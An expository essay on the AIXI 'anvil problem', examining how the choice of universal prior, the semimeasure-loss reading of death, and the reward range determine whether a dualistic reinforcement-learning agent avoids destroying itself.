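# Choosing a universal prior so that a dualistic agent avoids destroying itself

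## The agent, its prior and the falling anvil

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It starts with no particular knowledge of the world it will act in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives each world a starting weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers treat it as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

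AIXI also treats the world as something outside itself, the way a player treats a game on a screen. A real machine based on AIXI would be inside the world, where a falling object could break it. The main thing AIXI's definition leaves to the designer is the choice of starting weights, which together make up the agent's *prior*. Could a designer choose a prior that would keep the machine from destroying itself?

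### Actions, percepts and environments

Leike and Hutter (2015) give a compact version of the model in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action a_t from a finite set and then receives a percept e_t, made up of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history.

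An *environment*, written ν, is a hypothesis about what lies at the other end of this exchange. For any sequence of actions it gives the probability of any sequence of percepts, written

ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

These probabilities must be *chronological*, which means that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken. They need only form a *semimeasure*, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Some authors interpret the shortfall, called the *semimeasure loss*, as the probability that the agent dies.

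AIXI allows for a shortfall because it draws its environments from a list of programs, some of which stall and never produce another percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can pick out the programs that yield proper probabilities, so the list has to include the defective ones. The full list, AIXI's *hypothesis class*, contains every *lower semicomputable* chronological semimeasure. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate its probabilities from below with better and better estimates, even if the program never indicates how close they are.

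### The prior and the reference machine

A *universal prior* gives every environment in this class a weight w_ν greater than zero, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The agent predicts with the weighted sum, the *universal mixture*:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

After each percept, Bayes's rule raises the weight of the environments that gave the percept a high probability and lowers the weight of the rest.

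The usual weights are w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight.

However, program length depends on the programming language, and the theory does not specify one. The designer has to pick a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine whose language determines which environments count as simple. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreters between two machines need at most c bits, the weights the two machines give an environment differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. Theorists can ignore this factor for many purposes, but it can be large. A 100-bit interpreter allows a factor of about 10^30.

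What remains is the agent's goal. A discount γ_t says how much a reward at step t counts, and Γ_t is the sum of the discounts from step t onward, which must be finite. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, after history h and action a_t, is

V(h a_t) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e [γ_t r_t + Γ_(t+1) V(h a_t e)] · ν(e | h a_t),

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, r_t is the reward that e contains, and π chooses all later actions. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means full reward at every remaining step, and 0 means no reward ever again. If an environment stops sending percepts, the missing future adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as zero too.

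AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in the mixture ξ. A policy's value in a mixture is the average of its values in the member environments, weighted by each environment's current weight. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is therefore optimal only on average and only relative to its prior. It need not be the best policy in any particular environment, including the one it actually runs in.

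### What makes the agent dualistic

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic", meaning that they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Its example is Alexei, who plays a video game. The game turns sequences of button presses into pictures. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about the brain he uses to play it.

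Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the point more exactly. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but its policy stands fixed from outside, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. One can see this in the calculation that AIXI performs when it plans. It looks for the action a_t that achieves

max over a_t, Σ over e_t, max over a_(t+1), Σ over e_(t+1), and so on,

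of total reward, with each path weighted by its probability under ξ. The environments determine the sums. The maxima belong to the agent, and no environment can take one away. Even along a path where an anvil has flattened the computer at step t, the calculation goes on to choose the best action at step t + 1.

AIXI can still consider very bad futures. An environment in which the camera goes dark, the robot arm stops responding and the reward stays at zero forever is computable, so it is in the class and has positive weight. But the class contains no environment in which something hits the processor and AIXI's process of choosing actions stops or malfunctions as a result.

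A second limitation is often mentioned alongside the first. AIXI is not computable and its environments are lower semicomputable, so no environment in its class contains an exact copy of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, in a world with two such agents, each agent's true environment therefore lies outside its own class. A computable agent could avoid this problem and still plan as though nothing could affect its policy.

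### The anvil problem

The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He said the same of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of limited length and running time. He argued that because both agents are dualistic, neither can represent the possibility that an outside event might change the structure of its own computation, so neither recognizes the anvil as a threat.

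*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents this worry as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil strikes, and Bensinger answers that this depends on the agent's past. An agent that has always lived in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed grit on its camera lens might even expect a clearer view with the camera gone. Curiosity can then lead the agent to destroy itself. If it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may conclude by good Bayesian reasoning that it should jump to find out.

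The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that no environment in AIXI's class describes the agent's own calculation as something breakable, which follows directly from AIXI's definition. The second is a forecast that AIXI will therefore destroy itself. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger proves the forecast, and it does not follow from the first claim alone. An agent might still avoid anvils simply because it expects no reward after one lands. Bensinger, replying to a reader, allowed that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death. Whether AIXI avoids the anvil in time depends on how much weight it gives to futures without reward, and the prior affects that weight.

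### Why an agent depends on its prior more than a predictor does

AIXI takes its weighting of hypotheses from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. In this setting, a poor choice of reference machine does limited harm. When the method predicts a deterministic, computable binary sequence, it makes fewer mistakes than a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and changing the machine alters that bound only by a constant. The predictor can recover from its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

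An agent's data depend on its actions. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own course of action but generally not the value of actions it never takes, and that its prior can therefore bias it indefinitely. They show that AIXI has no counterpart to the predictor's guarantee. Fatal actions are the extreme case, because an agent that doesn't drop the anvil gets no direct evidence of what would have happened, and one that drops it and is wrong about the result gets no later evidence to learn from.

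A small example shows how much can hang on the prior. Suppose that carrying on as usual is worth 0.5. Dropping the anvil is worth 0.9 if it turns out to be harmless (the figure can include whatever the agent learns from the experiment) and 0 if it is fatal. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to "fatal". Dropping the anvil is then worth 0.9 × (1 − p), and the agent refrains only if

0.9 × (1 − p) < 0.5, which means p > 4/9.

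So the agent must assign death a probability of nearly one half before it has run the test. It can use indirect evidence, such as what anvils do to eggs and to other machines, but only to the extent that its hypotheses connect those cases with its own.

The threshold also depends on the value of carrying on. The less carrying on is worth, the surer the agent must be that the anvil is fatal before it will leave it alone. If carrying on were worth 0.8, a probability of death above 1/9 would be enough to deter the agent. If it were worth only 0.1, the agent would have to assign death a probability above 8/9.

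In the same example, suppose that only two environments remain, one harmless and one fatal, and that both have produced the same percepts so far. Bayes's rule then leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged from the prior. If their shortest programs are equally long, p is 1/2 and the agent refrains. If the fatal environment needs one extra bit, p falls to 1/3 and the agent drops the anvil. The real mixture contains infinitely many environments of each kind, so the actual comparison is between two sums of weights. Still, the constant that can be ignored in prediction is easily large enough to decide whether this agent survives its first test. Bensinger expects the fatal side to need the extra bits, because a program that ends an unbroken run of experience must contain an instruction to do so.

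### Three ways to alter a prior

Proposals for "fixing the prior" can mean quite different operations, which change different things about the agent.

A designer can *reweight* the class by keeping every environment and changing only the weights. One way is to switch to another reference machine. Another comes from Leike and Hutter, who prove that scaling down a universal mixture ξ and adding weight to any environment ρ in the class gives another universal mixture. Suppose the agent above that put p at 1/3 uses such a mixture, with half the weight on ξ and half on a ρ that predicts the same as ξ until the anvil drops and zero reward from then on. The probability of "fatal" rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the value of dropping the anvil falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the agent carries on as usual. Every environment keeps some weight, so evidence can still overturn the designer's bias if the agent gathers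 it.

A harsher option is *deleting*, in which the designer sets the weights of some hypotheses to zero and scales up the rest. Bensinger's character Xia proposes deleting every hypothesis in which decent rewards continue after observations that a programmer would recognise as signs of imminent death. The prior is then no longer universal. Because Bayes's rule multiplies weights, a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so if the designer deletes the true environment by mistake, the agent cannot recover it. Genewein and colleagues say of AIXI in general that restricting the hypothesis class adds strong assumptions, and that changing the reference machine is a softer way to favour worlds like ours.

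The designer can also *add* new kinds of hypotheses to the class. Xia suggests adding an output symbol for death and removing every program that predicts any other symbol after it, which combines addition with deletion. A more ambitious approach is to enlarge the class until it contains agents like AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter describe such work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers gave the environments access to a "reflective" oracle. Reweighting can make an agent surer of a hypothesis it already has, but it cannot change what the hypothesis is about, so it cannot replace such additions.

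### Four views

The main views of the anvil problem differ over which of these operations, if any, the agent needs.

Some hold that the agent needs no special prior because the standard one already covers death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Others would have the designer shift prior weight towards worlds where damage to the machine ends all reward. This is uncomfortably close to Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow almost any policy because it expects zero reward forever if it deviates. A third view is that training is enough, because an agent rewarded for backing away from some hazards will use its skill at finding patterns to generalise to hazards it has not met. Bensinger and Yudkowsky reply that the fault lies in the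 hypotheses rather than their weights, since every hypothesis describes a source of percepts and none describes a world in which the agent's own thinking takes place.

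## The view that the standard prior already includes death

The argument for keeping the standard prior unchanged depends on the semimeasure loss. If Martin and colleagues are right to interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, the standard prior already includes a risk of death, and the designer may not need to add one.

### Two definitions of death

For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss is

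L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a),

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e. If an environment gives a 70% chance of a lit room and a 20% chance of a dark one, the loss is 0.1, and in that remaining tenth of cases the environment sends nothing at all. Without a new percept the agent's policy has nothing to respond to, so the exchange stops for good. Martin and colleagues call this *semimeasure-death*. The definition is very general, because for any sequence of death risks there is some semimeasure with exactly those losses. Leike and Hutter had mentioned the same reading a year earlier, next to another on which the environment comes to an end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea to policies: if the probabilities of an agent's possible actions fall short of 1, the agent may at some point fail to act and cease to exist.

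Death can also take the form of a *death state*, a trap that the agent can enter but never leave. There, the agent receives the same observation and reward at every step, whatever it does. The reward determines how bad dying is, while the observation makes no difference because the agent can no longer do anything useful with it.

Martin and colleagues prove (their Theorem 5) that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes reward, provided the death state gives zero reward. For any environment μ, they build a second environment μ′ with one extra percept, which stands for death. Ordinary percepts keep the probabilities they had in μ. The death percept gets the probability missing from μ, and once it appears it repeats forever, so the probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1. Futures without the death percept contribute the same amount to a policy's value in both environments.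 In futures with it, every step from death onwards has zero reward and adds nothing to the value. Each policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the best policy in μ is also the best in μ′.

They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. This answers part of the anvil worry, but the theorem only establishes what value the agent assigns to an ending. It does not establish how likely the agent thinks an ending is, or whether it expects one in the right situations.

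The value an agent assigns to a future in which it dies also depends on which value function the designer picks. Hutter's original *iterative* value function adds up the rewards through some distant step m, weights the total by the probability that percepts last until m, and lets m grow without limit. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts it, such an agent values only the futures in which it lives forever. If every action carried a 1% risk of death, the chance of living forever would be zero, so every policy would have zero value and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Martin and colleagues instead use the *recursive* value function given earlier, which counts the rewards an agent earns before it dies.

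### Why the reward range matters

Two further theorems concern AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ from the start. Martin and colleagues assume that AIμ always has at least one action whose value is not zero. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7), because that action is worth zero and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available (Theorem 8), because every way of staying alive is worth less than zero.

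Suppose that AIμ can either carry on and earn 0.5 at every step or drop an anvil that will certainly destroy it. Carrying on is worth 0.5 and dropping the anvil is worth 0, so it carries on. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0. This changes neither the world nor how the agent ranks the rewards it can receive. But carrying on is now worth −0.5 and dropping the anvil is still worth 0, so the agent drops the anvil.

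In most of reinforcement learning this shift would be harmless. Another 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter, *On the Computability of AIXI*, notes that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the environment is a proper probability measure. The reason is easy to see from the value function. Adding a constant d to every reward changes the value of a policy from V to

V + d · S,

where S is the discounted share of the future that the agent can expect to live through. In a proper measure S is 1 for every policy, so all the values move together. In a semimeasure S depends on what the agent does. A positive d then acts as a bonus for staying alive and a negative d as a bonus for dying.

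The flip doesn't require negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the exchange ends before the reward arrives. With a discount of 2^(−t) at step t, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and 1. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the dangerous one 1/3, so the agent chooses the dangerous one.

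A designer who adjusts the prior without also setting the reward range may therefore make the agent more likely to destroy itself. Making death more probable after the anvil drops protects only an agent that expects more than zero reward from living. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the same change makes the anvil more attractive, because death is worth zero. Raising the bottom of the reward range can also lower the probability of death needed to deter the agent. In the earlier example, this probability falls from 4/9 to about 0.21 if rewards run from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. A designer who doesn't want the agent's choice to depend on the reward range in this way can add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

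Martin and colleagues suggest that the flip could make agents safer. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became able to, and it might do that instead of improving itself without limit. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and that it would be hard to design a safe way for it to die.

### What normalizing the mixture does

Probabilities that fail to add up to 1 look like a defect, and Solomonoff proposed a repair. *Solomonoff normalization* divides the probability of each possible next percept by the total for all of them:

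ξ_norm(e | h a) = ξ(e | h a) / Σ_e′ ξ(e′ | h a).

Normalization produces a proper measure, so shifting the rewards no longer changes what the agent does. But it also removes semimeasure-death. Suppose AIXI gives 99% of its weight to environments that stop producing percepts when the anvil lands and 1% to environments in which the anvil is harmless. Only the harmless environments produce a next percept, so normalization scales their 1% up to 100%. The agent then plans as if the anvil could not hurt it. In the perilous environment, normalization raises the value of always choosing the dangerous action from 2/3 to 2, twice the value of playing safe.

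Normalization leaves death states in place, because an environment that sends a blank screen and zero reward forever has no missing probability to redistribute. The two kinds of death that Theorem 5 makes equivalent are therefore no longer equivalent once the mixture is normalized, and all of the agent's caution must then come from death states.

### What the agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it can only estimate its risk of death. Its estimate is the loss L_ξ of the mixture, which goes to zero over time in a safe environment, as it should, but also in a dangerous one.

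To show this, Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with μ_norm, the safe environment that results from normalizing it. Suppose that μ gives the agent a probability L of dying at some step, and the agent survives. μ gave the percept it then receives only 1 − L times the probability that μ_norm did, so Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by 1 − L. These odds can never rise (Theorem 10), because only the agent's death would favour μ, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. For example, if μ is the true environment and the agent starts with even odds, then after it survives 50 steps that each carried a 10% risk of death, the odds of μ against μ_norm fall to about 1 to 194.

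Theorem 11 extends the result from a pair of hypotheses to the whole mixture. If μ is computable, the total expected squared gap between the predictions of ξ and those of μ_norm is at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm). Because this bound is finite, the gap shrinks to zero, and so does the estimated risk of death, whatever the true risk is. An agent that keeps surviving falling anvils will come to think that anvils are harmless, even if it has only been lucky.

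The convergence holds only for the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where one action is always safe and brings the same percept every time, and the other is to jump, which means certain death. AIXI never jumps, so its history consists entirely of safe steps. On those steps, the risky environment and a safe alternative predict the same things, so the evidence never favours either. In the paper's words, AIXI learns that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal", meaning that it becomes sure it will go on living but still believes that a jump might kill it.

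This is encouraging for anyone worried about the anvil problem, because it means that an agent's caution about untried actions does not fade just because its past actions were safe. However, the example begins with an agent that already refuses to jump. Theorem 7 guarantees the refusal for AIμ, which knows that the cliff is deadly. For AIXI, the refusal depends on the initial weight of the deadly environments, which none of these theorems specifies. If AIXI had started out confident that the jump was harmless, a history of safe steps would have left that confidence in place too, until it jumped.

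### Does predicting death cost extra bits?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that a fatal program needs extra bits whatever AIXI has experienced, because some shorter program will always reproduce the same history and then continue as before. His character Xia objects that some histories do point towards an ending. A Solomonoff inductor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 ought to expect 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger replies that a real agent's history will be an irregular series of ups and downs, nothing like a countdown, in which every bad spell has so far come to an end. He compares AIXI at the edge of the cliff to someone who has been burned and cut by a toaster all morning but has no good reason to think that the next attempt at toast will end the universe.

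If the argument is right, the numbers are bad. In the earlier case with only two environments left, k extra bits give the fatal one 2^(−k) times the weight of the harmless one, and the probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + 2^k).

If the fatal program is three bits longer, its probability is 1/9. Ten extra bits reduce that to about one in a thousand, and twenty to about one in a million. To stay above the threshold of 4/9, the fatal program can be at most about a third of a bit longer. Twenty extra bits is plausible, because a program that stops at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and picking out an arbitrary step from the first million takes about twenty bits.

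Years after the dialogue appeared, Cole Wyeth replied in a comment under it that the stalling programs already make AIXI consider histories that end, even if the class contains no halting programs. Wyeth accepts that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but sees no reason it could not be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

The reply matters because a program can hang without containing an instruction to stop. For example, a program might produce each percept by searching a list for the next item with a certain property. When no such item remains, the search runs forever and the output ends. To continue the output, the programmer would have to add a rule for what to do when the search fails. In that case survival requires the extra bits, so Bensinger's "always" is too strong.

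Whether an anvil is such a case depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose AIXI has seen enough of the world that its leading programs simulate the physics of the room, including the robot. To predict percepts, each program also needs a read-out rule that selects, from the simulated room, the data that AIXI receives. If the rule is "report the next frame that the camera sends", the program waits forever once the camera is destroyed, and the percepts end. If it is "report the contents of these memory cells at every tick", the program reports whatever the wreckage holds, which may well be all zeros. Neither rule needs any code specific to anvils. A program that predicts the agent will go on seeing the laboratory and collecting its usual rewards needs additional code to switch to another source of data when the hardware breaks.

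A commenter called Cyan made much the same point under the dialogue. Cyan argued that once an agent has learned how the world works, a program that predicts normal experience after the crash must be longer because it has to treat one chunk of the universe as special. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program AIXI takes seriously must treat that chunk as special anyway, since that is where its inputs come from. Both are partly right, because every program needs a read-out rule, but a rule that makes an exception for broken hardware adds length.

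Learned physics can reverse the extra-bits argument, but only if the agent learns about its own camera and memory before it gets near an anvil, and only if the wreckage produces a low reward. Early on, the agent's shortest programs may be crude regularities, such as "the room looks as it did a moment ago", which don't include the camera and continue past the crash without extra bits. Bensinger's argument works well against an agent in that state. The second condition fails if the broken memory cells fill with noise that reads as rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent will then expect an average reward of 0.5, which is no worse than carrying on in the earlier example.

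A third commenter, matheist, suggested how an agent might learn the relevant physics safely. Several machines running AIXItl would share a room, and each could read the others' observations and rewards. When an anvil fell on one machine, the others would see its data turn to garbage. If the shortest explanation of all the data used the same read-out rule for every machine, each survivor would then expect its own data to turn to garbage if an anvil fell on it.

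### Death or ignorance?

So far the argument has assumed that when an environment stops sending percepts, the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and Wyeth calls the death interpretation insufficiently justified in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post announcing their paper.

Wyeth argues in an informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, that the death reading is "flawed in both directions". Percepts are most likely to end after histories that have a short description. The destruction of the machine may be one of these, since it happens only once and is fairly easy to specify. But many others have nothing to do with damage, such as reaching a step with a very round number. AIXI could also expect the machine to be destroyed without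 expecting its percepts to end, for instance if it predicted a black screen and actions that no longer had any effect.

The mismatch matters less when the risk of ending at step one million is the same whatever the agent does, since that mostly makes the agent a little more impatient. But the loss deters the agent from dropping an anvil on itself only to the extent that the loss is larger after dropping the anvil than after leaving it alone, and the definition of the loss doesn't ensure that.

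Wyeth and Hutter propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance, so a program that stalls has failed to predict what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a *credal set*, which contains the probability distributions produced by every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations of the history. As a rule for choosing actions given this set, they study the *Choquet integral*, which here amounts to the expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

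With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is exactly what the death reading assumes. The two readings then give every policy the same value, so the same behavior can be interpreted as avoiding death or avoiding ignorance. They differ when the lowest possible reward is not zero. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so on the ignorance reading the worst that can follow an interruption is a reward of 1 at every later step. The dangerous policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe policy's 1, and the agent takes the risk. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, and the agent that dropped the anvil to escape from −0.5 per step would now leave it alone. More generally, every distribution in the credal set describes an endless future, so adding a constant to all the rewards changes every policy's value by the same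 amount and can no longer make a cautious agent suicidal.

The protection now depends on the agent's pessimism, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. If that probability is unallocated, one could just as naturally assign it to the programs that do make predictions, as Solomonoff normalization does. In favour of normalizing, they report that the normalized mixture can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence, which the unnormalized one fails to do. Normalizing would therefore improve the agent's predictor, but it would also eliminate semimeasure-death.

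The essay also sketches, without fully proving, why a universal mixture might naturally be pessimistic. After any history that is easy to describe, a short program can behave normally up to that point and then produce the worst possible continuation. But a similar construction gives a short program for the best possible continuation. For an agent holding an anvil, one short program would predict zero reward forever, and another, perhaps about as short, would predict full reward forever. If the agent considered only these two programs and weighted them equally, dropping the anvil would be worth 0.5, the same as carrying on.

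## The view that the designer should write the danger into the prior

The standard prior gives some weight to futures in which an anvil ends the agent's rewards, but its definition doesn't guarantee enough weight to keep the agent from destroying itself when it first picks up an anvil. A designer could add that weight in advance, because people already know that anvils wreck computers. AIXI cannot learn this from its own destruction, and the prior is the only place to put the knowledge before the first percept arrives.

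Humans seem to acquire some of their caution in a similar way. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V asked how AIXI could learn to favour the right hypotheses when some mistakes are permanent. V_V's answer was that humans manage it with innate priors and tutoring, and that something similar should work for AIXI in principle. Cyan doubted that AIXI needed the help but had no objection to giving an AI true prior information. Even Bensinger wrote that AIXI "fails in its prior", in reply to a reader who thought that a suicidal AIXI would merely waste money. He argued that a clever agent can reduce its ignorance by gathering data, but may never correct a bias it started with.

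The concrete proposals come from Xia, a character Bensinger uses to move quickly through ideas. Xia warns that these views are not necessarily those of Hutter or other real AIXI theorists. Before turning to the hypotheses, Xia makes a suggestion that leaves the prior unchanged. AIXI, as usually presented, counts rewards only up to a fixed horizon, and Xia says that not caring about anything later is "as good as being dead". Bensinger replies that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, while a disaster can strike before it. The horizon also gives the agent no reason to avoid anvils, because it arrives at the same step whatever the agent does.

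### Deleting the happy endings

The designer picks out the sequences of percepts that reliably indicate imminent death, deletes every hypothesis in which more than the minimum reward follows one of them, and renormalizes the rest. Xia expects the result to stay very close to Solomonoff's prior.

Let D be the set of warning sequences. Once the agent's history enters D, every hypothesis that survives the deletion predicts the minimum reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's future is then worth zero, regardless of how the remaining weights are distributed. In the earlier example, the agent would leave the anvil alone only if it gave death a probability above 4/9. Deletion raises that probability to 1, however long the fatal programs are.

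Bensinger objects that nobody can write down D. It would be easy to formalize a ban on high rewards after a particular clock tick, but that ban would be useless. A ban covering every sensory sign of death would be very useful, but AIXI's definition has no terms for expressing it. The programmer would seem to have to work out in advance every sequence of webcam images that might precede the agent's death. Even a crude camera with 100 × 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^10,000 different images, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

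The best reply is that, instead of a list of dangers, the designer could use a classifier, a program that reads a history and reports whether it seems to be leading to the agent's destruction. But if the classifier misses a danger, the agent has only the standard prior to protect it.

A false alarm is worse. If the classifier flags any large dark shape that fills the camera's view, it will flag a technician leaning over the lens. The rewards will continue as usual, but every hypothesis left in the class gave that outcome a probability of zero. Updating by Bayes's rule then means dividing by zero, so AIXI's next action is undefined.

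The designer could instead keep the unwanted hypotheses at a very low weight, by mixing one part of the standard mixture ξ with a million parts of the protective one. The agent then survives the false alarm but loses its protection. Every protective hypothesis rules out reward after any sign in D, so a reward after the technician's shadow refutes them all at once. All the weight then moves to the standard mixture, which leaves the agent no more careful with anvils than an ordinary AIXI. A separate rule for each hazard would limit the damage, but only for hazards the designer has thought of.

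Deletion can also distort beliefs about other things. Take an agent that has never seen its camera go dark, and suppose three hypotheses fit its history equally well:

- The shortest says that neither anvils nor darkness affect the rewards.
- One that is six bits longer says that the rewards end for good when the camera goes dark, as it does when an anvil lands.
- One that is ten bits longer says that the rewards end only when an anvil lands.

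At first, the agent thinks there is about a 1.5% probability that switching off the lights would end its rewards. Deleting the first hypothesis leaves the other two at odds of 16 to 1, which raises that probability to 94%. The designer wanted the agent to avoid anvils, but this change makes it avoid switching off the lights instead.

Editing the hypotheses would avoid this. The designer can pass each program's output through a filter that changes nothing until the classifier flags a sign of death, then sets the reward to zero from then on. If the classifier flags anvils and not darkness, the first hypothesis now predicts that darkness is harmless and anvils end the rewards. It keeps its full weight, so the agent's estimate for the lights stays at 1.5%. The designer also doesn't have to identify the offending programs, which no general procedure can do for programs of unlimited length and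 running time. Up to the flagged moment, the agent predicts exactly what an unaltered AIXI would, so any false belief is limited to what follows the classifier's mistakes.

### A symbol for the end

Xia later proposes expanding the programs' alphabet from {0, 1} to {0, 1, 2}, with 2 standing for DEATH, which doesn't require anyone to recognise danger in a picture. Bensinger objects that the label changes nothing, because AIXI would predict a 2 just as it predicts a 0 or a 1, and would then predict more 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2. Xia says that one might as well add halting programs at that point, since a machine that stops supplying experiences resembles death more closely than a special symbol does.

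The designer only has to specify a rule about symbols and the reward that goes with a 2. The rule does not refer to anvils or any other object, so the agent cannot get false beliefs about them from the rule or learn that they are dangerous.

Martin and colleagues later used nearly the same device, an extra percept that repeats forever, to prove that death states and missing probability are equivalent. Xia's symbol therefore adds little to what the standard prior can already represent, but it lets the designer choose the reward for death and normalize the mixture without removing the probability of death.

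Bensinger's main complaint in *The Problem with AIXI* is that a 2 would be as unexpected to an agent that has seen only 0s and 1s as the word PINEAPPLE in a series of numbers. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating probabilities from counts, illustrates how improbable a 2 would seem. With three possible symbols, it puts the chance that the next one is a 2 at 1/(n + 3) after n symbols without one, or about one in a million after a million symbols. A living agent will never have seen a 2, because it would not survive seeing one.

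AIXI uses more than counts, however. The designer could give more weight to programs that predict death by choosing a reference machine on which they are shorter. In some programming languages, reading a missing entry returns a special "null" value by default. A reference machine could similarly return a 2 whenever a program reads from a camera that no longer exists. Predicting death after a crash would then take no extra code, and predicting survival would require an exception. This works for programs that represent the camera as a single object that can go missing, but not for a program that simulates the room atom by atom, since all the atoms are still there after the anvil lands.

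Bensinger raised a further doubt about halting programs in the comments. He thinks a program that halts describes the end of everything, not a world that continues without the agent. The difference would matter a great deal to an agent with goals for the world after its death, but AIXI counts only the rewards it receives, so it values both endings equally.

A reader, Armok_GoB, proposed a variant that depends on how the agent measures time. The designers teach the agent that it affects the world only through a tiny voltage, and that if the voltage is cut off, time skips forward until someone restores it. They also give it a prior in which the risk that everything ends depends on how long the universe has been running, not on how many bits the agent has output. If this risk is 1% a year, an agent that expects to wait a thousand years for repairs gives itself about one chance in 23,000 of receiving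 another reward.

Most of this story is true. A computer has no record of the time it was switched off, and the designers could safely demonstrate this to the agent. The danger is that the agent may expect someone to repair any damage. If technicians have always restored the voltage within an hour, the agent may expect an anvil dropped on its computer to interrupt it for only an hour.

### A childhood in hell

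Xia also proposes running AIXI in a simulation of hell when it is first created. The agent would have a record of awful experiences from before its body existed, and Xia expects it to conclude that it will return to them if its body is destroyed. With rewards between 0 and 1, hell could be a long run of zeros. An agent that expects endless zeros after its body is destroyed acts just like one that expects to be annihilated. Xia argues that this behaviour matters more than the precise reason behind it.

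This proposal trains the agent without changing its prior. The designer has to specify a simulation, and the agent's weights on hypotheses change only when it updates on the simulated percepts by Bayes's rule. The designer therefore cannot specify what the agent learns.

Suppose that hell lasts for a million steps, after which the designers connect the agent to a robot in a laboratory. One program that fits this history outputs a million zeros and then the data from the laboratory, with no return to hell. It needs up to about twenty bits to specify the time of the change. Another program simulates the laboratory, including the moments when the designers started the computer and attached the body. It outputs the camera's data when there is a working body and zeros when there is none. This program needs no extra bits for the time of the change, because the simulation determines it. It also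 predicts zeros after the anvil lands, so Xia's plan might work on an agent that already knows a lot of physics. But a third program simulates the laboratory and outputs whatever signal the designers feed into the computer. It needs no extra bits for the time of the change either, and it describes what actually happened. It gives the agent no reason to expect hell after an accident.

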